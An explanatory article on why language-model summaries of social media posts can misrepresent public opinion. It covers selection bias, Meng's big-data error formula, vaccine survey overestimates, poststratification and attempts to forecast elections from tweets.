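# Can language models faithfully report what a population is saying online?

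## What a faithful report of online opinion would have to get right

Opinion summarisation is the task of condensing many texts in which people state their views, such as social media posts, product reviews or replies to a public consultation, into a short account of what those people think. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do this quickly and fluently. An analyst gives the model a set of posts, asks for the main views, and gets back a paragraph with claims such as "people are saying the new road charge is unfair". Here "people" may mean those who wrote the posts the model read, everyone who posted on the platform, or the inhabitants of a country, and a summary can be accurate about one of these groups and badly wrong about another.

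Platforms show visitors AI-generated summaries of what users post. *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) lists Amazon, Google Maps and the Chinese social network Weibo as examples, and Columbia Journalism Review describes a tab on X where the chatbot Grok summarises trending topics from popular posts. Governments use models on consultation responses. The British guidance page *Consult* (2026) has a waitlist for a tool of that name, with a rollout across government planned for 2027. Republican strategists in the United States use a program that scans millions of social media sites a day for shifts in public sentiment, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). AI developers also seek public input, though not always from posts. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide on how its models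 should behave, then amended its Model Spec, which sets out their intended behaviour.

Much of the appeal of using language models is that they save money and labour. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that a model can cluster and summarise thousands of contributions that trained facilitators would otherwise read and sort, so each extra participant requires only a little more computing. Jackson and Martin (2024), in *Forget Deepfakes*, interviewed American political professionals about the same prospect. One candidate told them that a two-question poll had cost $15,000 in 2023, far more than an AI phone caller whose conversations a model could then summarise. Two consultants complained that many existing tools for monitoring social media were poor and prone to error, so Jackson and Martin asked what benchmark the new tools would be improving on. Two years later, the Axios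 article's evidence of accuracy is one unnamed strategist's remark that the scanning program is "crazy accurate at predicting trends".

### A town of 1,000 and a road charge

Suppose a council wants to charge drivers for entering the town centre. Of the town's 1,000 residents, 600 favour the charge and 400 oppose it. Thirty supporters post about it online once each, while seventy opponents post four times each.

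| Who or what the analyst counts | In favour | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Posters | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Posts | 30 | 280 | about 10% |

A model would be correct to report that posts in this town are overwhelmingly opposed, but wrong to report that residents are. The posts misrepresent residents' views even though nobody lied and no fake accounts took part.

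The residents are the *target population*, meaning the people whose views the report claims to describe. The *posters* are the members of that population who write publicly on the platforms studied. *Selection error* is the gap between a sample and the target population that arises from who or what got into the sample, and here it comes to about 50 percentage points. Odds make it easy to see where those points go:

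odds in the posts = odds among residents × (supporters' rate of posting ÷ opponents' rate of posting) × (posts per supporting poster ÷ posts per opposing poster)

Among residents, 600 are in favour and 400 are against, so the odds of support are 1.5. Five per cent of supporters posted, compared with 17.5% of opponents, which multiplies the odds by about 0.29. Each supporter who posted wrote one post, and each opponent who posted wrote four, which multiplies the odds by 0.25. The odds among posts are therefore about 0.107, or 30 posts in favour to 280 against.

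An analyst can undo the last of these factors by counting accounts instead of posts, so long as each poster has one account. Support then rises from 10% to 30%. Correcting for the difference in posting rates is much harder, because it requires knowing how many supporters and opponents stayed silent, which the posts don't show. Collecting more posts doesn't help either. Meng (2018) summarizes this trap as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves" in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*.

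### What drops out between the resident and the paragraph

The full chain runs from people to posters, to posts, to the *corpus* (the posts or comments collected and available to the model), to the part of the corpus that the model uses, and finally to the written summary. Most of these links predate language models. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) catalogues the errors that arise when researchers infer public attitudes from online activity, adapting a scheme that survey methodologists use for polls. It separates errors of representation, where the wrong people stand in for the population, from errors of measurement, where the right people's views are captured inaccurately. A summary can contain both.

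Each platform has different users, and those who discuss politics on it differ from the rest. In *The Expressed Public*, a University of Michigan dissertation, Li finds that participation is selective and driven by events, so much so that platforms from Bluesky to Truth Social behave as "distinct publics". Some participation also comes from *bots*, which are accounts or submissions that are run by software and pass for a person's. *Machine-written text* is text that a language model has generated or heavily edited, though a real resident may have posted it. *Astroturfing* is organised activity that poses as spontaneous public support or opposition, and it can use bots, language models, paid people or any mixture of them.

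Fake posts can move a summary closer to the truth, which makes them hard to detect from the result. Suppose a firm hoping to run the toll cameras sets up 20 fake local accounts, and each posts 15 times in favour of the charge. Supportive posts rise from 30 out of 310, or about 10%, to 330 out of 610, or 54%. The new figure is much closer to the residents' 60%, so a summary based on it would seem accurate when compared with a poll.

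Pollsters ask everyone the same question, but people who post online choose what to write about without being asked. *Expressed opinion* is what people choose to say in public, and it can differ from what they privately think. Sen and colleagues describe how a platform's design and norms affect that choice. A character limit makes posts terse, for example, and users may hold back views they expect to be unpopular on the platform. Li proposes treating social media as a measure of political expression, with its own strengths and conditions, rather than as a flawed substitute for a survey. Such a measure may be exactly what a council needs to learn which arguments are circulating, but it becomes a problem if the council treats the result as a vote.

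Next, someone has to collect the posts. A platform's *research API* (application programming interface) is its official channel through which approved researchers' programs can request data. The platform decides what data to provide. Researchers then usually narrow the request with keywords, which can skew the corpus without anyone noticing. Sen and colleagues give the example of a search for "Trump", which returns posts about Melania Trump and about playing a trump card but misses posts that only say "the president". Researchers can filter out the irrelevant posts later, but that won't recover the missing ones, which may come disproportionately from one group, such as teenagers who use other words.

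Suppose that opponents in the road-charge town like to call the charge a "road tax". The phrase occurs in 200 of their 280 posts but in only 5 of the supporters' 30. An analyst who searches for it gets a corpus in which 2% of the posts support the charge, and can't tell from that corpus that the other 105 posts exist.

The model may not use the whole corpus either. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) notes that a model can take in only so much text at once and that processing large inputs is expensive. So a person or program picks a subset. One way is to use X's "popular posts", but popularity is hardly a neutral basis for a sample. Because the selection and the writing can each go wrong, Liu and Zhang measured them separately in their audit of Weibo.

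Finally, the model has to interpret the posts, weigh them and write the report. In interpreting them, it is easy to confuse *sentiment*, which is how positive or negative a text's tone is, with *stance*, which is whether the text supports a stated proposal, opposes it or does neither. "Furious that the council has delayed the road charge *again*" has a negative sentiment and a supportive stance. A program that scores tone would count its author as an opponent of the charge. Sen and colleagues describe a related problem in measuring presidential approval, where a warm post about a president may be about the president's family rather than how the president is doing the job. They also show that the result depends on how posts are counted. An analyst can average each user's posts, take the view each user expresses most often, or count every post as a separate person. The last method gives more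 weight to people who post more.

*Coverage* is the degree to which a summary conveys a given person's or group's opinion, and a short paragraph cannot give every view much of it. Enríquez and colleagues, who broadly favour using models this way, warn that model-written summaries often under-represent minority viewpoints. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* also notes a tendency to overweight the majority when nobody controls the mix of inputs. Most residents of the road-charge town support the charge, but supporters wrote only a tenth of the posts, so a model with this tendency would under-represent them even more than the posts do.

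### Three claims that one summary can make

A summary can be faithful to the texts supplied to the model, to the whole conversation on the platform, or to the target population. Each kind of faithfulness needs different evidence.

Research on automatic summarisation has mostly dealt with the claim about the texts. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the input document, so checking for hallucination requires only the summary and that document. The hallucination is *intrinsic* if the model misrepresents material from the document (for example, by calling a former mayoral candidate a former mayor) and *extrinsic* if the model adds something the document does not contain.

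Tests with human judges can go further, though they still start from a fixed set of texts. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected written opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten questions, 3,000 in all. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary on the same question for representativeness, informativeness, neutrality and whether they approved of it as a basis for policy. This design can show when a model flattens or slants opinions. But the researchers recruited the participants and asked them the questions, so it cannot show who would have posted unprompted on a social network.

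Checking the claim about the platform requires knowing what the model did not see. An accurate summary of the "road tax" corpus would report almost no support for the charge. That summary would match its input but misdescribe a conversation in which one post in ten was supportive. To catch the error, a checker needs the other 105 posts, or at least a fair sample of everything posted.

A summary can describe a platform's posts perfectly and still be wrong about the population. Suppose that in a second town of 1,000, 100 residents favour the charge and 900 oppose it. Thirty supporters post once each and 70 opponents post four times each, in the same words as in the first town. The posts from the two towns are identical, so a model working only from them has no basis for describing the towns differently. Yet "Residents are overwhelmingly opposed" is true of the second town and false of the first.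 An analyst cannot tell which town the posts came from by comparing the summary with them, so passing that test does not show that the summary is right about the population.

A report can also be accurate about the population without being faithful to the posts. If a model read the first town's 310 posts and wrote "about 60% of residents support the charge", the claim would be true of the town, but it would still be an extrinsic hallucination because nothing in the posts supports the figure.

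A claim about the population needs support from information outside the corpus. The standard source is a *probability sample*, in which every member of the population has a known chance of being chosen, whether or not they speak up. Pollsters often add *poststratification*, which reweights the sample so that its groups match their known shares of the population. Reweighting posts this way helps only to the extent that posters resemble the silent members of their own group. If young supporters stay quiet and young opponents don't, giving young people more weight won't correct the distortion.

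The road-charge problem arose in practice in New York in 2024, apparently without a language model being involved. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's subways and buses, invited comments on a $15 peak toll for driving into Manhattan below 60th Street and received 25,628. According to Streetsblog New York City's *Supporters of Congestion Pricing Outnumbered Foes 2-1 in Final Input* (2024), an internal MTA tally classed 60% of the comments as in favour, 32% as against, and the rest as neutral, irrelevant or unclear. The article opened with "The people have spoken", and an MTA official said it was unsurprising that "a solid majority of the public" would support the programme.

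A month later, a poll by Siena College Research Institute (2024) found 33% of New York City's registered voters in favour and 64% opposed. Statewide, 25% were in favour and 63% opposed. Siena Research Institute's press release, *NYers Say Trump Manhattan Trial is 'Legitimate,' 54-30%* (2024), reports that 517 of the 806 respondents came from a telephone sample and 289 from an online panel, and that Siena weighted the combined sample to match census figures and party registration. The margin of error was 4.1 points for the whole state and would be wider for the city alone. Registered voters are also not the same group as residents or commuters. But these limits are far too small to explain the gap between a 28-point lead among comments and a 31-point deficit among city voters. The MTA may well have counted its comments perfectly, but it was a mistake to treat them as the opinion of the public.

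The skew favoured the charge in New York but ran against it in the invented town, so an analyst cannot simply assume that objectors are louder and correct for that. A figure for one group can also be reported as if it covered everyone, as happened with London's public consultation on extending the zone where drivers of more polluting vehicles pay a daily fee. A newspaper claimed "80% opposition", but according to *Daily Mail corrects column on opposition to ULEZ expansion*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, that was the figure for business owners in outer London who had responded. Among all who answered the question it was 59%, and Full Fact points out that the respondents did not necessarily represent Londoners.

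Two polls that *were* designed to represent the city's adults gave opposite results. A poll for the mayor's office found 51% support in July 2022, and one for the Conservatives on the Greater London Authority found 51% opposition that November. Some opinion may have shifted in between, but the questions also differed. The mayor's poll presented the expansion as a way to tackle air pollution and counted as supporters everyone who wanted it earlier than planned, on schedule or later. The Conservatives' poll presented it as a way to raise revenue, named the £12.50 charge, and asked only whether the expansion should go ahead.

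## Why more posts do not cure a skewed sample

An agency once asked Meng, a statistician at Harvard, whether to trust a survey of 5% of a population or administrative records covering 80% of it. The answer depends on how people came to be in the records. Meng's 2018 paper shows how much it depends on that, with a formula that applies to posts as well as to records:

error = correlation × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × standard deviation

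The error is the sample's average minus the population's average. For a view that people either hold or don't, the average is the share who hold it.

The *correlation* measures how strongly being in the sample is associated with holding the view, across the whole population, including its silent members. It is zero if supporters and opponents are equally likely to be in the sample, and positive if supporters are more likely to be. The second factor depends on f, the fraction of the population in the sample. It equals 3 when f is a tenth, 1 when f is a half, and 0 when the sample contains everyone. The *standard deviation* measures how divided the population is. For a yes-or-no view, it is highest, at 0.5, when the population is evenly split, and zero when everyone agrees.

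The derivation takes a few lines of algebra. Give each person two numbers: R, which is 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else, and G, which is 1 for people who hold the view and 0 for everyone else. The average of R is f, and the share of the sample that holds the view is the average of R × G, divided by f. Subtracting the population's share gives:

error = (average of R × G − average of R × average of G) ÷ f

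The part in brackets is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation times their two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing it by f gives √((1 − f) ÷ f). The formula is exact for any sample, random or not, as long as the recorded views are the ones people hold.

### What 25 million posters are worth

Suppose a country has 250 million adults, evenly split on a proposal, and 25 million of them post about it. Suppose the correlation between supporting the proposal and posting about it is 0.05, which is small by the usual standards of statistics. The error is then 0.05 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.075, so 57.5% of posters are in favour, compared with 50% of adults. A small difference in posting rates is enough to produce this error, with 11.5% of supporters posting and 8.5% of opponents.

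Meng converts such errors into an *effective sample size*, the size of the simple random sample that would typically do as badly. It is roughly f ÷ (1 − f), divided by the square of the correlation. Here that comes to 44. For estimating national support, the 25 million posters are therefore about as accurate as a random sample of 44 people, which has a typical error of 7.5 points.

Many people find this hard to believe at first, but Meng's answer is that random sampling is the surprising part. In a population of 250 million, it keeps the correlation between people's opinions and whether they are in the sample down to around 0.00006. Self-selection doesn't limit the correlation this way, so its disadvantage relative to random sampling grows with the population. In a town of 2,500 adults, a random tenth would typically be off by 3 points, so a 7.5-point error from self-selection is two and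 a half times as bad. A random tenth of the whole country would typically be off by a hundredth of a point, which makes the same 7.5-point error about 750 times as bad.

Suppose a language model reads the posts and classifies everyone's stance perfectly. If it reads 1,000 posters chosen at random, it will find about 57.5% in favour, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of 3.1 points. If it reads all 25 million, it will still find 57.5% in favour, with a margin of 0.02 points. Reading more posters reduces the random error but leaves the bias unchanged. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), which applies Meng's formula to the 2024 American presidential election, derives a general rule for close races: if the correlation and the fraction sampled stay fixed, the distance from the truth grows with the square root of the sample size, when measured in the standard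 errors that an analyst unaware of the bias would report.

Recruiting new posters could reduce the error, unlike reading more posts from existing ones. If half of all adults posted and the correlation stayed at 0.05, the error would shrink to 2.5 percentage points. Even then, a sample of 125 million people would be only as accurate as a random sample of 400.

Counting posts instead of people can make the error much larger. Meng extends the formula to weighted samples, and a tally of posts weights people by how often they post. The second factor becomes √((1 − f + c²) ÷ f), where c is the standard deviation of posts per poster divided by the mean. If c is 2, meaning a minority of posters write much of the total, the factor rises from 3 to 7. A correlation of 0.05, now between how much people post and what they think, would produce an error of 17.5 points.

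The model can't calculate the correlation from the posts alone. Meng could estimate one for the 2016 presidential election only because the votes had since been counted. In a large online survey, the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. That sounds harmless, but with responses from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, it would leave an effective sample of about 400. (This is for raw responses, before any weighting.)

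The fraction who post about an issue is usually smaller still. According to *Online and Social Media Data As an Imperfect Continuous Panel Survey*, a small fraction of a percent of the online population discusses any one topic on a given day. If one adult in a thousand posts, the second factor is about 32, and a correlation of 0.005 gives an 8-point error on an evenly split issue. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes data quality, which the correlation measures, as the only one of the three factors that an analyst controls. That may be true for survey designers, but an analyst collecting posts has little control over who writes them.

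### A quarter of a million answers a week

Researchers had a rare chance to see this error in surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic, because the United States counted vaccinations. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys of American adults with the official record of first doses from January to May 2021.

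| Survey | How it found respondents | Responses | Overestimate in mid-May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | Invitations to a random sample of active Facebook users | About 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Texts and emails to a random sample of households with known contact details | About 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | A standing panel, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses | About 1,000 a wave | 4 points |

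The smallest survey's 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's effective sample size fell below 10 in April. The official count was imperfect, but even if it was off by 5%, the Facebook survey's error in May was at least 14 points.

The Facebook survey weighted for age and gender but not for education, so people without a college degree were still under-represented by nearly 20 points after weighting. That can't fully explain the error, because the Census survey did weight for education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only age and gender, as Facebook's survey did. It overestimated vaccination by 2 points, at a time when the Facebook survey was 11 points too high. Careful recruitment seems to have mattered more than the weighting.

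Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), two of the Facebook survey's designers, agree in *Big data, big problems* that it overestimated vaccination, but object that misreporting may have contributed to the gap as well as selection. The two large surveys asked people directly whether they had been vaccinated. Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had been, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one possible answer. Reinhart and Tibshirani raise the possibility that unvaccinated respondents found this question easier to answer honestly. They also show that two errors can cancel out. Suppose half of a population is vaccinated, only vaccinated people respond, and half of them misread the question and answer "no". The survey reports 50%, which is correct by luck. A model's misreadings of sarcastic posts could likewise cancel a skew in who posts, so one accurate total is weak evidence that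 the method works.

Similar comparisons in other countries show that neither a large sample nor a small one guarantees accuracy. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that the Facebook survey, with a median of 25,000 responses, was off by 37 points on average, while a designed survey of about 2,700 was off by 14. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 surveys differed significantly from the official vaccination rate among people aged 18 to 59, and the median error across all 34 was 9.8 points. All three American surveys at least began by choosing at random whom to approach, whereas a collection of posts lacks even that initial random selection.

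### Reweighting posters to match the population

Poststratification, or reweighting by group, can remove some of the error. The analyst divides the population into groups of known size, such as age bands from a census, and finds the share in favour among the posters in each group. The analyst then multiplies each share by the group's proportion of the *population* and adds up the results.

This gives the right answer if, within each group, posters and non-posters hold the same views on average. Suppose half of a country's adults are under 45, but 800 of the 1,000 who post are under 45. In both cases in the table, 70% of younger adults and 30% of older adults are in favour, so the true figure is 50%.

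| | All adults in favour | Posters in favour, case A | Posters in favour, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 (800 posters) | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| 45 and over (200 posters) | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Total before reweighting | 50% | 62% | 74% |
| Total after reweighting | 50% | 50% | 65% |

In case A, young people post more but are otherwise typical of their age group, so reweighting by age corrects the total. In case B, supporters of every age are more likely to post than opponents. Reweighting corrects the age mix but leaves a 15-point error. Collecting ten times as many posts in the same proportions would still give 65%.

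Reweighting can also make an estimate less accurate. If 55% of the younger posters and 30% of the older ones were in favour, the raw total would match the true figure of 50%, because the excess of young people would happen to offset the silence of young supporters. Correcting for age alone would move the estimate to 42.5%.

The method has corrected some extremely skewed samples. Before the 2012 American presidential election, researchers polled users of the Xbox gaming platform, and 93% of the panel were men. *Forecasting with nonrepresentative polls* reports that the adjusted estimates were in line with those of leading poll analysts, who had aggregated hundreds of conventional polls. *The Mythical Swing Voter* explains that the researchers divided voters into more than 6,000 groups by sex, race, age, education and state. Many groups had too few respondents to give a reliable average, so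 the researchers used a regression model that estimates small groups partly from similar ones. (The full technique is called multilevel regression and poststratification.) Adjusting for demographics was not enough. The researchers also needed to adjust for party, ideology and vote at the previous election, which they could do because they had asked respondents for this information at registration.

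Few people who post online supply such a profile. A language model can guess it from what they write, as in *PoSSUM* (2025), a method for polling X users, but errors in the guesses carry over into the weights. Even an accurate profile would help only if it captured what made people post. Someone may post about a road charge because they drive to work every day, which a census table of age and sex doesn't record.

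### Whether the trend can be right when the level is wrong

A campaign that only wants to know whether support is rising can use a skewed sample if the error stays constant. If posts overstate support by 7.5 points in both March and June, the difference between the two months is correct, because the change measured from posts always equals the true change plus the change in the error.

Reinhart and Tibshirani defend the Facebook survey, which they and their colleagues designed to catch local rises in COVID-19 symptoms quickly, not to measure national levels. The share of respondents who knew someone ill nearby tracked official case counts closely for much of the pandemic. By early May 2021, the rank correlation between the survey's state vaccination rates and the official figures had risen to 0.8. Even in late March, when the states differed little and the correlation was poor, their simulations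 suggest that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as well. The effective sample size below 10 describes the survey's estimate of the national vaccination rate, and it would be a mistake to apply it to every other use of the same data.

But the Facebook survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising nationally, as Bradley and colleagues point out. Reinhart and Tibshirani use a simple model to show how this can happen even if nobody's willingness to respond changes. Their model splits the population into two equal groups. People in the first are twice as likely to be vaccinated as people in the second and four times as likely to answer the survey. When everyone in the first group and half of the second have been vaccinated, the true rate is 75% and the survey reports 90%. Earlier, when the true rate was 15%, the survey would have reported 18%. It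 would therefore get the direction of the trend right but show a rise of 72 points instead of 60.

A skewed sample is sure to show even the direction of a change correctly only if opinion in every group moves the same way. Suppose young people write 80% of posts but make up half of adults, and posters are typical of their age group. Support starts at 50% in both age groups, then rises to 60% among the young and falls to 30% among the old. Support has then fallen from 50% to 45% among all adults but risen from 50% to 54% among posters.

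All these examples keep selection stable, meaning that each kind of person remains as likely to take part as before. A dramatic event can quickly change that. Barack Obama appeared to lose support after performing poorly in the first presidential debate of 2012. Pew Research Center polls had him ahead by 51% to 42% among registered voters in September and tied at 46% in early October. But Gelman and colleagues noticed that the share of respondents who remembered voting for Obama in 2008 had also dropped, from 47% to 42%, so either people remembered their votes differently or different people were answering.

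Researchers could separate these explanations using the Xbox panel, because it had recorded respondents' party and past vote before the debate. For two weeks afterwards, Democrats were much less likely than Republicans to take part, even among people of the same age, sex, race, education and state. Adjusting for party, ideology and past vote removed most of the swing.

The same thing can happen with posts. In the country with 25 million posters, 11.5% of supporters and 8.5% of opponents were posting, and support among posters was 57.5%. If a scandal doubled the opponents' rate to 17% without changing anyone's mind, support among posters would fall to 40%. A summary would then report that opinion had turned against the proposal, even though it drew on over 10 million more people than before.

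Posts are more prone to this problem than the Facebook survey was. Facebook invited a new random sample of users every day, whatever was in the news, but people often post because of the same event that might change their opinions. An analyst can check for new arrivals by following the accounts that were posting before the event. If those accounts' views stay steady while the overall total swings, a change in who is posting probably explains most of the swing. This check can't show whether people who never post have changed their minds.

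## Surveys that compare people who post with the wider public

Researchers can find out how much people who post differ from everyone else by surveying people about what they don't say online, or by using posts to forecast an election and comparing the forecast with the result.

### How few people do the posting

About 22% of the US population uses X, according to *The 2024 U.S. Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll* (Cerina and Duch, 2024), and people with high incomes or more education are heavily overrepresented among users. Far fewer people post on a given day. The paper cites a count of everything posted in a single 24-hour period, when X was still called Twitter, in which about 8 million American accounts posted some 70 million tweets. Even if each account belonged to a different person, those people would make up less than 3% of the population.

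Some users also post far more than others. In 2021, Pew Research Center found that the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter wrote 97% of all tweets by American adults. If everyone in the active quarter tweeted equally often, and so did everyone in the other three quarters, the standard deviation of tweets per user would be about 1.7 times the mean. Any unevenness within the two groups would raise it. The 1.7 is close to the ratio of 2 in the earlier example, where counting posts instead of people more than doubled the error.

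Bluesky, a social network similar to X, makes nearly all its activity available to researchers. Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues (2025) recorded this activity from December 2024 to May 2025 for *Politics and Polarization on Bluesky*. On an average day, about 1.9 million accounts liked something and about 1 million wrote a post. A summary of posts therefore misses many people who liked something but didn't post.

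The most active users can produce almost all the posts in a corpus. For *POLITISKY24*, Rostami, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2025) monitored three Bluesky feeds about American politics for 16 days in November 2024 and selected the 8,561 accounts with at least ten posts in those feeds. Over their time on Bluesky, these accounts had written or reposted 18.4 million items, an average of more than 2,000 each. Rostami and colleagues chose them for being active, so they aren't typical users, but an analyst who collects posts from political feeds will come across this kind of account.

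### What people hold back

*Silence and Noise* (Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 390 American social media users and interviewed 20 of them. The survey covered politics, social justice, health, the environment, technology and religion. For each subject, participants gave their private opinion on an issue, said whether they would post about it, and rated the opinion they would express in public.

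On average, participants agreed that their public and private opinions differed and that they felt pressure to conform. But 29% said they amplified their opinions online. One interviewee had posted strong support for Black Lives Matter because his friends expected it, although he had no strong opinion. Another participant had posted milder views about Palestine than they held, for fear of being called antisemitic. A model reading their posts would probably mistake the first for a committed activist and the second for a moderate.

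People were more likely to stay silent if they thought few of their connections agreed with them, if they rarely posted, or if they had a large audience. Perceived agreement had the clearest association with silence, which suggests that the same person might speak up in some places but not others. A supporter of the road charge might post about it in a cycling group but say nothing on a neighbourhood page full of angry drivers. An analyst who collected posts from that page would underestimate its members' support for the charge.

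How openly people share opinions also depends on the type of platform. One participant kept personal opinions off LinkedIn in case an employer saw them, while others found it easier to be open on Reddit, where most people post anonymously.

Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to stay silent. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference, but the result gives analysts no reason to assume that one party's voters are shyer and correct for it.

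The survey also suggests that posts can make a subject look more divisive than most people find it. Participants were less willing to post about the subjects they collectively rated as most divisive, such as politics. But within each subject, the people who considered it more divisive were slightly more willing to post about it, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.31.

These findings are all self-reported. Wang and colleagues did not compare the answers with participants' actual posts, and someone who hides an opinion from friends might also hide it from a researcher. The 29% is the share of people who agreed with statements about amplifying their views, not the share of posts that are exaggerated. The participants were volunteers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Wang and colleagues chose the sample size using a formula for a 5% margin of error, which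 assumes a random sample.

The survey measured how strongly people expressed their opinions and deliberately excluded cases where someone publicly took the side opposite to their own, so it can't show how common such reversals are. Cerina and Duch, whose polling method relies on sincere posts, suspect that misrepresentation is rare, and the survey provides no evidence against this. If a model only counts who is for and against, milder wording has little effect on its results as long as the stance is still recognisable. Silence is a bigger problem because people who stay silent aren't counted.

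### Platforms where nearly everyone agrees

Salloum and colleagues used a language model to work out what Bluesky users thought about ten political topics. For each user, the model read up to ten posts the person had written or reposted, then labelled the user as for, against or neutral.

| Topic | Most common side | Neutral | Opposite side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump administration | 82% opposed | 17% | 1% |
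| Russia–Ukraine war | 71% for Ukraine | 29% | 1% |
| LGBTQ+ rights | 75% in favour | 20% | 5% |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion programmes | 53% in favour | 27% | 20% |

Opinion was less lopsided on some topics, such as artificial intelligence, on which 72% of users were neutral. But the figures for the Trump administration cover almost a million users, and the researchers began collecting data six weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election with just under half the vote. Bluesky's users outside the United States account for some of the difference, but surely not for a ratio of 82 to 1.

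The size of the smallest groups is uncertain. Salloum and colleagues only spot-checked the labels, and the model made most of its mistakes on sarcasm and very short posts. If it mistook 1% of Trump's opponents for supporters, that would account for most of the 1% it labeled as supporters. The study also considered only English-language posts that somebody had reposted, so it would miss Trump supporters who neither reposted anyone nor were reposted themselves.

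Grouping users by whom they repost can give a false impression of balance. Salloum and colleagues found three such groups in the Trump discussion, but opponents made up between 78% and 99% of each. If an analyst had a model summarise each group and gave the three summaries equal space, readers might think they were seeing three sides of a debate.

Giving Trump supporters more weight would correct the imbalance only if those who still choose to post on Bluesky resemble the rest of his voters, and the two groups may have little in common. There are enough of these users for a poll, since one per cent of the users in this discussion is about 10,000 accounts. In the Michigan dissertation, Li uses language models to infer who is posting and what stance they take. Li tests whether people who post can represent members of the public who share their opinion, and how the answer changes across platforms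 and events.

Salloum and colleagues suggest that users may be sorting themselves into like-minded platforms, with Bluesky at one end and Truth Social, Trump's own network, at the other. They studied only Bluesky, so they offer this as a hypothesis, but Li's finding that the two platforms' users behave as distinct publics is consistent with it.

Combining posts from such platforms does not produce a balanced sample. Suppose that 1% of posts on one platform support a president and 95% on another do. If an analyst collects 80,000 posts from the first and 20,000 from the second, support comes to about 20%. With the quantities reversed, it comes to about 76%. The result depends almost entirely on the share of posts taken from each platform, so reporting the two figures separately would be more informative.

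### The argument over predicting elections

In 2010, Andranik Tumasjan and colleagues reported that counting tweets came close to predicting the result of Germany's 2009 federal election. They collected about 100,000 tweets that mentioned German parties before the election. On average, each party's share of mentions was within two percentage points of its share of the vote.

Andreas Jungherr and colleagues replied that this depended on which parties Tumasjan and colleagues had counted. They had included only parties already in parliament, which left out the Pirate Party, a new party with many supporters online. The Pirates won 2% of the vote but would have come first in mentions if they had been included. Jungherr and colleagues also showed that the size of the error changed with the dates chosen for the count.

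Daniel Gayo-Avello reviewed this and similar studies in 2012 and objected that they weren't really predictions, because the researchers had done the analysis after the elections. They could have chosen, even unintentionally, the parties, dates and search terms that worked. He also criticised the studies for ignoring how Twitter users differ from voters.

Later attempts to forecast elections from Twitter also failed, and Cerina and Duch attribute this partly to how forecasters built their samples. Cerina and Duch treat each account as a survey respondent, which lets them apply the corrections pollsters use. Their work is probably the strongest case for measuring public opinion from posts.

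### A first test on the 2020 election

Cerina and Duch (2025), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, collected tweets mentioning Trump or Joe Biden before the 2020 American election. They used the language model GPT-3.5 to estimate each user's age, income, education, past vote and current voting intention from a handful of the user's tweets. They then estimated the result in each state using multilevel regression and poststratification.

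Reweighting by these traits alone failed badly in simulations when supporters of one candidate were more likely to be on the platform than otherwise similar supporters of another. Cerina and Duch added a correction for this, applied to the odds.

Suppose 70% of a sample supports a candidate, but polls put national support at 52%. The odds of support are 2.33 in the sample and 1.08 in the polls, so the sample overstates the odds by a factor of about 2.15. The correction divides each group's odds by that factor. A group with 80% support in the sample has odds of 4, which fall to 1.86, or 65% support.

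The correction needs a figure for national support, which Cerina and Duch took from FiveThirtyEight, a site that combined polls into forecasts. They therefore used the posts to estimate how support varied between states and groups, while conventional polling largely determined the overall level. Someone who wanted to use posts instead of polls could not apply this correction.

The table compares how well different methods estimated the gap between the two main parties in each state. The errors are root mean squares, which give extra weight to large misses.

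| Method | Typical error in a state's margin |
|---|---|
| 4,459 X users, GPT-3.5 reading 10 tweets each | 6 points |
| 30,154 X users, GPT-3.5 reading 5 tweets each | 10 points |
| X users, people reading 10 tweets each | 11 points |
| American National Election Study, an academic survey, with the same correction | 3 points |
| FiveThirtyEight's forecast | 5 points |
| 2016 result in each state plus the actual national swing | 3 points |

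With ten tweets per user, estimates from the posts were almost as accurate as a leading forecast. Estimates from the larger sample, which had five tweets per user, were less accurate. Cerina and Duch think this is because five tweets gave the model too little information, so it mislabelled more users.

The last row shows how much of a state's result is predictable from the previous election. Nobody could have used that method beforehand, since the national swing was still unknown, but it sets a demanding standard for any claim to have learned something new about individual states. Cerina and Duch also found that their ten-tweet estimates explained 22% of the variation between states in how the Democratic vote changed from 2016, and over 40% for the Republican vote. FiveThirtyEight explained about 60% of each. So the posts contained some new information, though less than the polls.

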